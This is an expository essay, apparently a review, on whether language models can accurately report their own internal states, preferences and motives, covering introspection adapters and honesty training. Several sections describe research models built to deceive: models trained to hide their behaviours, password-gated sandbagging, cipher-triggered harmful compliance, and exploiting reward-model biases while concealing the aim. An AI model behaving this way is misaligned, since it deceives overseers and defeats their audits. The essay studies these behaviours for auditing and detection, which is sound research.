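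Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task with Singh and colleagues' objections in mind. The model sees ten labeled words and must give the label of the word with an injection, or answer "none" if there isn't one. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, accuracy on injected trials was 54% for Qwen3 4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B. These scores cover only concepts that the researchers had selected because each model located them well. With digits in shuffled order as labels, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection.

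The researchers traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The first group, which they also call gates, affects whether the model reports a position, and the second affects which position it reports. To test this, they copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the second group's outputs from a run with an injection at another word. The model usually named the word from the second run. Resetting the first group suppressed reports of a position even when the second group still carried the location.

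They also replaced one of the ten words in the text with the concept's name, without an injection, and the models rarely picked it out. This suggests that the models don't mistake every odd word for an injection, though an odd word is a milder disturbance than a prompt that declares an obsession. A more direct test would be to run Singh and colleagues' obsession prompts and measure the gates. If those prompts suppressed the gates just as an injection does, the mechanism would be a general detector of oddities.

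Zou and colleagues don't think that would disqualify it. They argue that detecting a change that arises inside the model can count as introspection by Lindsey's criteria. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means, but either way, a developer learns much less from a report that something is unusual than from one that identifies what it is.

### Which standard suits which question

The right label depends on what the developer wants to know about the essay assistant.

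| Question | Suitable label | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Would it praise this poem? | Its actual reply | A close relative trained on the same replies |
| How often does it praise users' work? | Its measured rate | Other models' average rate |
| Would it still praise the poem if a stranger had written it? | Its reply with the label changed | A close relative trained on the same comparisons |
| What does this feature respond to? | A description from examples | Whether the description predicts new examples |
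| Has someone altered its activations? | Whether researchers did so | Unrelated questions, and prompts with similar effects |

Behavior is the better standard for most of what developers want to ask. It takes fewer resources to measure, the labels are more certain, and changing one detail of a prompt can reveal a cause as well as an outcome. Descriptions of features are less dependable. When Li and colleagues scored the existing descriptions by how well they predicted a feature's activity, the descriptions got 43.3, slightly less than the 45.1 for those written by the model the researchers had trained. Internal labels are necessary when the question is about the internal state itself, such as whether someone has tampered with a model, and they can help show whether a report depends on that state.

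Labels based on behavior or internal states don't directly identify a motive. Suppose researchers find a feature in the assistant that becomes active when an essay is labeled as the user's, and the assistant gives less praise when they suppress that feature. They could train the assistant to report the feature's activity and its effect on praise. But the feature might represent a wish for the user's approval, concern for the user's feelings, or just the fact that the user wrote the essay. To choose between these explanations, the researchers would need situations in which they lead to different behavior, such as a user who says that only harsh criticism will please them. If the assistant then became harsher, that would favor the first explanation, but "seeks approval" would still be the researchers' inference from several measurements. If they were wrong, a model trained on that label would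 learn their mistake.

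## Preference weights: reporting how a decision was made

Developers can measure how much each feature of an option counts in an assistant's choices, even though they may be unable to label its motive. If the essay assistant judged which of two essays was better, over many pairs, its developers could work out how much weight it gives to clarity, to originality and to whether the user wrote the essay. These *preference weights* are more informative than a rate of praise because they also predict choices between untested essays.

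In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to random preference weights, then asked them what the weights were. The models' reports were moderately accurate, and training on correct reports made them more accurate.

### Macbeth chooses an apartment

The researchers made up 100 agents, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth chose between apartments, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100. They rescaled each attribute so that its lowest possible value was 0 and its highest was 1. An option's score is then

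score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each w is a weight and each x a rescaled value. The agent takes the option with the higher score. Here is one choice for Macbeth, with invented numbers:

| Attribute and range | Weight | Apartment A | Apartment B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area (500–1,500 sq ft) | +30 | 1,200 | 800 | +12 |
| Ceiling height (8–12 ft) | −80 | 11 | 9 | −40 |
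| Direct sun (0–10 hours a day) | +50 | 4 | 6 | −10 |
| Street noise (30–80 decibels) | +20 | 40 | 60 | −8 |
| Walk to shops (0–20 minutes) | −40 | 10 | 4 | −12 |

Option B scores 58 points higher, mainly because this Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. The models trained on 5,000 choices, 50 for each agent. Each training example included the options and the agent's choice, but not the weights.

To find out which weights a model had actually learned, the researchers had it make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted a *logistic regression*:

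P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅))

Each d is A's rescaled value minus B's, and the regression estimates the weights b that best explain the 50 choices. A single choice is weak evidence about the weights, since someone who cared only about sunlight would also have picked B. But suppose A's ceiling is a foot higher than B's. With the weights above, this lowers A's score by 20 points, and it takes about 670 extra square feet to make up for it. If the model switches from B to A at around that difference in size, ceiling height must count about 2.7 times as much as floor area across their ranges. With many choices that involve different trade-offs, the regression can estimate all five weights at once.

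### How accurate the reports were

In separate conversations, the researchers showed each model two options and asked how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The model had to give the weights without stating a decision. The researchers averaged ten reports per agent and compared them with the weights inferred from the model's choices.

They then trained the models on correct reports for 50 of the agents, with one example for each, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the two halves swapped. The results are correlations:

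| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights in use | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports and the weights the trained model used | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and weights in use, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on reports for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The same for preferences nobody trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
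| The same for preferences nobody trained, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights. After the model was trained on reports, its reports accounted for about 55%.

Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the assigned weights as the training labels, although the weights the models actually used were slightly different. Where a model departed from its assigned weights, it had probably kept some common-sense preference, such as a preference for larger apartments. If the labels had included these departures, the model could have improved its score by reporting common sense.

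Because the weights were random, the models couldn't guess them from what most people want, as the original models' low scores confirm. The models also couldn't infer their weights from their past choices, as Bem thought people do, because they made those choices in other conversations. But random weights don't establish privileged access, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from the same 5,000 choices and each might have been able to report the other's weights.

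### How well people report their weights

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' scores are similar to the highest correlation found in people, which they give as about 0.80. That figure comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes or movies that varied on nine attributes, then reported the weights they had used. One of the studies found an even higher average, 0.86:

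| Choices | Average of each person's correlation | All participants analyzed together | Together, without people who used one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Movies | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

The second column of figures is closer to how Plunkett and colleagues scored the models, since they also analyzed all the weights together. By that measure, the trained models did about as well as the best group of people. But about half of the participants in the home studies based their choices on a single attribute, and most of them only had to name it to get a perfect score, whereas the models had to report five weights for each agent. People also had the advantage of having just made 100 choices themselves, though they hadn't been trained to report their weights.

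To test whether people were just inferring their weights from those choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate estimates. The observers' average correlation was lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. So people can meet the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, at least for deliberate choices between listed attributes. People's accuracy surprised specialists. When 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was 0.44.

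People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Some added up all the weighted values, while others used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their method. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models only on choices that followed a weighted sum, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which method it uses.

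*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) used a measure that shared preferences can't inflate. In the study, 239 people chose among homes with six attributes. For each attribute, the study correlated the weights people reported with the weights calculated from their choices, across people. Knowing that everyone cares about the mortgage doesn't help a person report whether they care about it more than others do. The average correlation was 0.54, and 0.53 when the same people repeated the task a day or two later. The weights people reported in the first session predicted 82% of their choices in the second, almost as many as the weights calculated from their first-session choices (84%).

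### Preferences that nobody trained

Developers mostly want to know about preferences they didn't deliberately put into a model. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had the models choose for 100 new agents, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The models hadn't been trained on these agents' preferences, so they had to rely on their own assumptions. Training on reports about the original agents still raised both models' correlations to about 0.7.

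This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model can report its preferences accurately by relying on common sense. A model that assumes buyers want quiet refrigerators will choose quiet ones and also report that noise counts against a refrigerator. Most other models would probably do the same. Shared preferences could therefore explain much of the correlation before training.

They don't by themselves explain why the correlation rose. The training labels were random, so they gave the models no reason to think that typical preferences were the right answers. But training may have taught the models how to use the scale. Suppose a model's true weights for five attributes of a refrigerator are −80, −60, 70, 90 and 50. If it takes "how heavily" to mean importance and reports 80, 60, 70, 90 and 50, the correlation is only 0.12. Once it learns to use negative numbers for attributes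 it wants less of, the correlation is 1, although it has learned nothing new about its preferences. This could also explain some of the improvement on random weights.

A simple control would compare GPT-4o's reports with GPT-4o-mini's choices for the same agents. If the reports fit those choices as well as they fit GPT-4o's own, they contain no information specific to GPT-4o. With more models, researchers could remove the average model's preferences, as Blandfort and Pawar did for rates of behavior, or calculate correlations across models, as Cash and Oppenheimer did across people.

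Another control would be to train a second copy of the model to report the preferences of people whose likes and dislikes are stated in the prompt. This copy would learn the scale but nothing about itself. If its reports about its own preferences improved as much as the original model's, learning the scale would be enough to explain the gain. Plunkett and colleagues ran neither control, so their result shows that report training carries over to new preferences, but not that it improves self-knowledge.

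Their question also names the five attributes, but a developer may be worried about an influence that nobody has listed. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared models' hotel choices with the reasons they gave. The reasons broadly matched what influenced the choices, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on choices, and at most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned it. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings overlooked position too. If developers asked the essay assistant only about clarity and originality, it could report both weights correctly without revealing that it favors the user's work.

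### A stored description or a live reading

Even a report of random preference weights might not depend on the decision process it describes. Training on Macbeth's choices could make the model choose apartments with low ceilings and, separately, teach it that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. If the model reports that learned fact, its answer is correct, but it hasn't monitored how it chooses.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem *causal bypassing*, because training produces an accurate report that isn't caused by the process it describes. A stored description may fail in a new situation, since training can't supply one for every case. A report that depends on the process itself is more likely to stay accurate. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish these two kinds of report, and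 Singh and colleagues make the same point while praising the experiments' controls.

The problem also occurs outside preferences. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to report their own internal signals were accurate on ordinary text but often failed to detect when researchers changed the signal.

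*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a result from Wang and colleagues as evidence for an introspective mechanism. They made a model favor risky choices by training only a single vector added to its activations, and the model could still report the tendency. One vector has little room for a separate description of the model's behavior. However, a vector for risk might make the model both choose gambles and call itself risk-seeking, just as a "bread" vector can make a model say "bread", so this result doesn't rule out causal bypassing either.

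Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs that choices and reports use the same parts of a model. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports. After 1,000 training steps, the weights it used correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at 0.25 with the weights it used. By step 3,000, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Models can therefore learn to report their weights accurately just from more training on choices. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well, but their reports didn't become accurate. In two of them, reports and weights were negatively correlated, which the researchers can't fully explain.

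By step 3,000, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suspect that it has to be available early enough for later layers to turn it into words. In a further experiment that supports this, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of Qwen3-14B made its reports much more accurate than training all 40.

For each of 32 new characters, they then trained one small adapter on the version from step 1,000 and another on the version from step 3,000 to learn that character's preferences. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting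 still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

This suggests that accurate reports and choices draw on some of the same information, but the extra training might have caused the difference in similarity, because all the accurate reporters came from the later version and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier version. When Atkinson and colleagues compared characters within the earlier version, similarity was only weakly related to how accurately the model reported their preferences (r = 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38). The scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are wrong.

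A model can use the same information to make a decision and to report on it without monitoring the decision itself. For example, it might store Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings once and use it both when choosing and when reporting. If later training changed that stored preference, the choice and the report should change together, which is much of what a developer needs. But the report would still miss an influence that arises only while the model is choosing, such as which apartment came first in the prompt.

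## Goals and motives: how far trained self-reports reach

An essay assistant could report all of its preference weights correctly, and its developers might still not know what it is trying to achieve. Researchers have tried to get broader self-descriptions by fine-tuning many copies of a model to behave in known ways, then training a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behavior. The descriptions are often correct, even for kinds of behavior absent from the adapter's training. But they describe behavior, and when researchers tried the adapter on a model built around one central aim, the model never stated that aim.

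### Two assistants with the same record

Suppose a company trains two essay assistants that give the same replies in every test. One aims to help writers, and it goes easier on users' own essays because it expects encouragement to keep them writing. The other aims at approval, and it goes easier on users' own essays because flattered users approve of it. A developer could ask four kinds of question about them:

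| Question about | What it covers | The two assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | One response to one prompt | Both praise this love poem |
| Disposition | A rate across many situations | Both praise 70% of users' essays and 40% of strangers' |
| Preference | How much each feature counts in a choice | Both give the same weight to who wrote an essay |
| Motive | The aim behind the pattern | One aims to help, the other aims at approval |

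A *motive* is the aim that explains a pattern of behavior and predicts what the model would do in new situations. Two assistants with different motives can behave identically until someone tries a prompt that their motives lead them to answer differently. For example, suppose a user is about to spend her savings on printing a weak novel. She asks whether it is ready and mentions that she can't bear criticism. One assistant tells her to wait, and the other congratulates her.

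The two assistants differ in motive, in this sense, only if they would act differently in some possible situation. If they would always act alike, the developer would have nothing left to worry about. Such a motive doesn't require feelings or conscious intentions.

Now suppose the developers train each assistant to describe itself, with labels taken from the tests.

1. The labels record only what each assistant did in the tests.
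2. The two assistants did the same things in the tests.
3. The two sets of labels are therefore identical.
4. Identical labels can't count "I aim at approval" as correct for one assistant and incorrect for the other.
5. So the labels can't teach either assistant which aim it has.

The first premise holds for every behavioral label, including rates and preference weights, because researchers calculate those from behavior too. The second is an assumption about this example, and developers could make it false by adding the novelist to their tests. That would distinguish these two assistants, but it might not distinguish an assistant that wants to help from one that wants approval in the long run and expects the novelist to thank it later. Developers also can't test situations that they haven't thought of or can't stage convincingly. The post *Load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement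 thesis* makes the general point that the same behavior can have different reasons, which lead to different behavior in other circumstances.

A trained assistant could still be right about its aim. If both assistants learned to say "I aim to help", one of them would be right. The conclusion also doesn't rule out an assistant learning its aim from something other than these labels.

### Reading an aim from the weights

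The best reply to this argument is that two assistants given the same prompt and settings can respond differently to the novelist only if their weights differ. Each aim therefore leaves some trace inside the model, so training the two assistants on identical labels could still produce different reports.

To use this, researchers would need labels from other models. Suppose they had already established the aims of several hundred models by observing them in situations where those aims lead to different behavior. They could train one adapter to make each of these models state its aim. If the adapter learned a general way to turn the trace of an aim into words, it might make the two essay assistants give different answers, both correct, even though no test had distinguished them.

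How far trained self-reports of goals reach depends on whether a model can learn a general way to read its aims from its activations. Models with different weights must differ somewhere, but an interview question may not make that difference show up in the activations, and similar aims may not leave similar traces in different models. Trained reports of simpler internal signals have generalized only partly. Tang and colleagues found that they extended to new positions in a text but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

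There is some reason for optimism, because models can sometimes describe their tendencies without being trained to do so. Betley and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that models fine-tuned only on examples of a tendency could sometimes name it afterward. Betley and colleagues call this behavioral self-awareness. However, it is unreliable, and it concerns tendencies rather than motives. Both essay assistants could truthfully say that they praise users' work more than strangers' without revealing why.

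### The forerunner: one adapter for many models

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a shared adapter of this kind. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the user's message began with a secret code. For example, when asked whether language models are smart, one version compared them to basketball stars if the code was there and answered normally if it wasn't. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

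Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. An outside model that guessed the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Every version got the same interview question, so the prompt couldn't reveal the topic, and the differences between their answers must have come from their weights. This rules out the shortcut that Singh and colleagues found in other experiments.

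The adapter could not report everything about a behavior, though. When Goel and colleagues trained one to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models they tried, which is about what guessing would achieve. They suggest, partly as speculation, that a model can name its topic just by producing a variant of the behavior it has learned, but that to name the code it would have to work backward from its ability to recognize the code.

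If they are right, motives may be harder to report than topics. A model fond of basketball has a strong tendency to write about it, so its report may be just another instance of that tendency. An assistant that seeks approval has no comparable tendency to write the word "approval". To report its aim, it would have to represent the purpose of its replies to thousands of different essays.

Each adapter also worked well only on the kind of change it was trained to read. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to state the headline behind a set of news stories that a version of the model had learned to write, and it scored 4.22. But the topic adapter scored only 1.25 on the news versions, and the news adapter scored only 1.22 on the topic versions. They attribute this to the small size and lack of variety of their training data.

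### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues continued this work with larger models and more varied behaviors. They fine-tuned 682 versions of Llama 3.3 70B in eight categories, giving each version a behavior they had chosen, called an *implanted behavior*. Some versions mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject. Others introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, always chose the cheapest home, downplayed fire risks, or answered math questions correctly only when the prompt included a password.

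They then trained one *introspection adapter* on many versions at once, using general questions about unusual or harmful tendencies. The correct answer was a first-person description of the version's own behavior. The training minimizes this loss:

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x)], where the model M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A computes p

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that implants behavior i, A is the introspection adapter, and ⊕ means addition. The question is x, the correct description is y, and E is the average over versions and questions. If a version gives the correct description a probability of 0.1, it contributes about 2.3 to the loss. If the probability rises to 0.8, the contribution falls to about 0.2.

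Training changes only A. The same A has to get one version to describe tidal pools and another to describe spelling errors, in response to general questions that don't give the answer away. It has to do this by making each version's own weights affect what that version reports, not by containing the answer itself.

After this stage, the adapter often produced invented reports. To reduce them, Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), using a tenth of the training behaviors that they had held back. They collected the adapter's reports on model versions with these behaviors and had another model score each report from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the truth. They then paired reports so that the better one scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. DPO makes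 the better report in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. This second stage improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

### Models that had learned not to confess

The main test used 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Many readily revealed the behavior in their answers when asked about it, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to.

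In the standard test, an AI investigator questions a model with the help of one extra tool, then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. It succeeds if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues report that the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

The adapter's lead may be smaller than this. Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate of 58.0% for their best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, and 53.2% for their second-best. If the two sets of results are comparable, the adapter beat the best tool by about one percentage point. The investigator also succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, because some behaviors, such as flattery, are obvious in a model's replies. So not every success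 with the adapter depended on a self-report.

The adapter's own output is more direct evidence. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This is impressive for models trained to deny what they do, but "at least once" is a lenient standard when a model answers many questions. The grading was lenient too. If a model's true behavior was withholding information from users who might harm animals, a report that it mentioned animal welfare in every conversation counted as correct. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge in a summary of the work that the rate of correct descriptions measures only true positives and doesn't show whether a developer would have found the behavior.

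Larger models benefited more from the adapter. On new implanted behaviors from the categories used in training, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, larger models in this range were no better at describing themselves, and the share stayed below 10% at every size.

Success on familiar categories was a poor predictor of success on unfamiliar ones. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of categories used to train the 14-billion-parameter model from one to seven, correct reports on new behaviors from the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose behaviors were less like the training examples, correct reports rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then leveled off. Llama, which is larger, did better on AuditBench, so a larger model may partly close the gap.

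The adapter also helped detect a kind of sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behave normally. None of the models used to train the adapter had seen encrypted text. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, and in 57.8% of attempts one of these identified the compliance with harmful requests. None of the reports mentioned the cipher. In one list that counted as a success, the first guess was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a claim the adapter often made up. A developer who didn't know the answer would have had to test all five guesses.

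### Sixteen symptoms and no cause

One of the models Shenoy and colleagues tested closely resembles the assistant that aims at approval. During training, companies often use a *reward model*, which scores replies in place of human raters and has biases of its own. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama to exploit 52 such biases and conceal its objective. All 52 behaviors serve the single aim of getting a high score from the reward model.

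When asked 100 general questions, this model admitted 2 of the behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, even though the adapter had learned to report only one behavior per model. The model's training hadn't directly instilled one of the 16. But the model never said it was trying to get a high score.

The aim may still have been readable. The adapter's training rewarded it for naming a behavior and didn't require it to identify what several behaviors have in common. An adapter trained on models with many behaviors and one aim, with the aim as the label, might do better.

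Alternatively, the model may have no single aim and may have just learned many habits that happen to please reward models. The behavior it wasn't directly taught is some evidence against this, since an aim, unlike a list of habits, should produce new behaviors. However, the model learned from documents as well as examples, and the documents may have described that behavior. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to give the model a new reward model with unfamiliar biases and see whether it tries to exploit them once it learns what they are.

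Some of the adapter's training labels did mention a purpose, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm." The researchers took this purpose from the description of a character, then fine-tuned the model on that character's responses. They could check that the resulting version downplayed fire risks, but it might have done so out of malice, from a false belief that fires are rare, or because it was playing a part. *Load bearing sincerity* argues that fine-tuning often reinforces whatever motive a model reads into an example. If that is correct, a model could learn exactly the intended behavior but with a different motive, and the label would be wrong about the purpose. To trust such a label, researchers would have to see the model act on the stated aim in situations that its training didn't cover.

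### Behaviors that were there from the start

In most of these experiments, the adapter reports something that fine-tuning added to a familiar original model. A developer who suspects that an assistant seeks approval has a harder problem, because that tendency may already be in the model the adapter would have to be trained on.

Shenoy and colleagues simulated this with two AuditBench models. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the other cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. They implanted other behaviors in copies of each model and trained an adapter to report only those. With the adapter applied, the original models described their older behavior in 8% and 10% of responses. When they instead added these same older behaviors after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

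Neither model ever reported its behavior before the researchers attached an adapter, and the rates with an adapter were 8% and 10%. Some of those reports could be accidental, because an adapter that produces made-up reports might sometimes describe such a behavior by chance. The right baseline is the rate for the same kind of adapter on a model that doesn't have the behavior, rather than the 0% measured without an adapter.

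When applied to the original Llama, which had no fine-tuned behavior to report, the adapter often described behaviors from its own training set that Llama didn't have. Shenoy and colleagues nevertheless write in their ICML abstract that the adapter induces "faithful introspection" in the original model as well as in its fine-tuned versions. They are more cautious in the full paper, where they don't claim that the adapter achieves introspection as Binder and colleagues define it.

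### How much to believe a confession

False reports are clearest as a problem in a test on *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). The UK AI Security Institute had made two models that sandbag, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an adapter whose training included sandbagging, the two models reported sandbagging or similar behavior in 33.0% of responses. AuditBench models, which don't sandbag, reported it in 15.8%.

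Suppose these rates hold for all models, one model in ten sandbags, and a developer asks each of 1,000 models once. Of the 100 sandbaggers, 33 would report sandbagging, but so would about 142 of the other 900, so fewer than one in five reports would be true. Asking each model many times would help if every sandbagger reported sandbagging more often than every other model. The two sandbaggers tested did, but two are too few to establish a pattern, and the comparison included no harmless models.

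The details of the claims were also mostly wrong. The models typically said they would answer some category of question incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password, which was the form sandbagging took in the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues suspect the adapter detected something like sandbagging but could describe it only in the terms it had learned in training. They also say it may have reacted to some unrelated feature that these models shared with the training examples.

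The reports also depended on the mix of training examples. Adding harmless expert characters to the training data lowered the average rate of correct reports of harmful AuditBench behaviors from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. A developer would therefore need to know how the adapter was trained before deciding how much weight to give a report that mentions no harm.

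Different training might reduce false reports. In a further experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes-or-no questions to the training, some of which asked whether the model had a particular behavior. Accuracy on these questions rose above 90%. This would only help a developer who already suspects a behavior and knows to ask about it.

### What the adapter adds

The adapter may mostly help the model report information it already has in a usable form. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Shenoy and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single vector added at one layer, and correct reports were still 2.38 times as frequent as with no intervention. A minimal adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Neither the vector nor the minimal adapter has much room to store descriptions of hundreds of behaviors.

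A small follow-up, *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026), tried vectors unrelated to self-description, taken from earlier research on roles that a model can play. The vector for "spy" made the models report their implanted behaviors about as often as the adapter did. So at least part of the adapter's effect may come from moving the model out of its usual assistant role.

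The examples in the post suggest another explanation for some of the successes. One version of the model had learned to structure every explanation as a round trip. When it was steered toward "spy" and asked what was unusual about itself, it said that its conversations feel like a journey and circle back to the starting point. This answer may describe the behavior, or it may only be an instance of it, which is what Goel and colleagues' account of their topic adapter would predict. A judge that checks for a match in meaning would accept the answer in either case.

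The post also reports that the adapter was easy to mislead. When the experimenters started the model's reply with words that pointed to the wrong behavior, the model nearly always falsely confessed to it. The original model did much the same without the adapter, so this is a general weakness of models that the adapter does not correct.

### Changes that nobody planned

Implanted behaviors are convenient because researchers know what the correct report is, but they are probably also easier to report. They come from short training on one theme, and someone described them in words before the model learned them. A motive that arose over months of training on many tasks might have more diffuse effects in the weights and not match any familiar description.

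Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested adapters on changes that nobody had chosen for the experiment. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that people had published for their own purposes, and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests differed from the original model's. They trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither on a given subject, such as cyberattacks. They then tested them on other people's models, on subjects left out of training, and on both together. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

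| What was new in the test | Original model | Most common training answer | Standard adapter | Modified adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Qwen3-14B | 64.6 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned models | Gemma 3 12B | 53.7 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Subjects | Qwen3-14B | 43.7 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Subjects | Gemma 3 12B | 45.0 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| Both | Qwen3-14B | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Both | Gemma 3 12B | 51.0 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

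When both were new, the standard adapter did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer in training. The modified adapter, which processes the original model's computation and the effect of fine-tuning separately, beat that baseline by 7.9 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Gemma. But on a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, even the standard adapter beat the baseline, by 33.8 to 21.7 for Qwen and 36.7 to 22.5 for Gemma. So the adapters picked up some information about unplanned changes, but not enough for a developer to rely on.

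Yoshida and colleagues also found that a classifier applied to the models' activations did about as well as the adapters, and better on new subjects. They conclude that self-reports have no clear practical advantage in accuracy on this task. Unlike the classifier, an adapter can describe a change in words, and the adapters' longer descriptions were much better than those of models without an adapter.

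Of these experiments, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of unplanned motives, but it is still about behavior. The label "riskier" would apply to a model that became more willing to write phishing emails, whether because it had a goal of pleasing the user, because it no longer recognized the request as harmful, or because fine-tuning had weakened its habit of refusing.

Researchers could test the reply to the underdetermination argument by training many pairs of models to behave identically on a fixed set of tests while pursuing different aims. They would confirm the difference in situations kept out of the adapter's training. After training an adapter on most of the pairs, they would ask each model in the remaining pairs which of the two aims it has. Someone who saw only the shared test results could do no better than 50%. A much higher score would show that the adapter had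 used information in the weights that the test results didn't contain. If the adapter also worked on pairs whose aims had emerged from ordinary training, developers would have a reason to ask the essay assistant why it flatters people.

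## Knowing and admitting: what honesty training adds

When the essay assistant denies that it favors answers that please its evaluators, it may not know that it does, or it may know and not say so. Self-prediction training is meant to address the first case, while *honesty training* addresses the second by teaching the model to say what it believes even when it would otherwise have hidden it.

| | Says that it flatters | Denies it or says nothing |
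|---|---|---|
| Knows that it flatters | Honest admission | Concealment |
| Doesn't know | Lucky guess or repeated label | Ignorance |

Self-prediction training is meant to teach a model about its own behavior so that it can report it honestly, while honesty training is meant to get a model to admit what it already knows but conceals. An unwittingly misaligned model doesn't know that it is misaligned, so honesty training alone should have no effect on this problem. Here, a model knows something only if it could put the information into words, so a tendency that merely drives its behavior doesn't count. In practice, knowledge comes in degrees, and a model might know that it grades some essays leniently without knowing which ones or why.

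*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) counts an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it matches what the speaker believes. An assistant that flatters users but sincerely denies it is honest but not truthful. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest, and argues that many tests meant to measure honesty measure only accuracy. Scoring a self-report against behavior has the same limitation, because a wrong answer gets the same score whether the model was mistaken or lying.

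### A secret in the instructions

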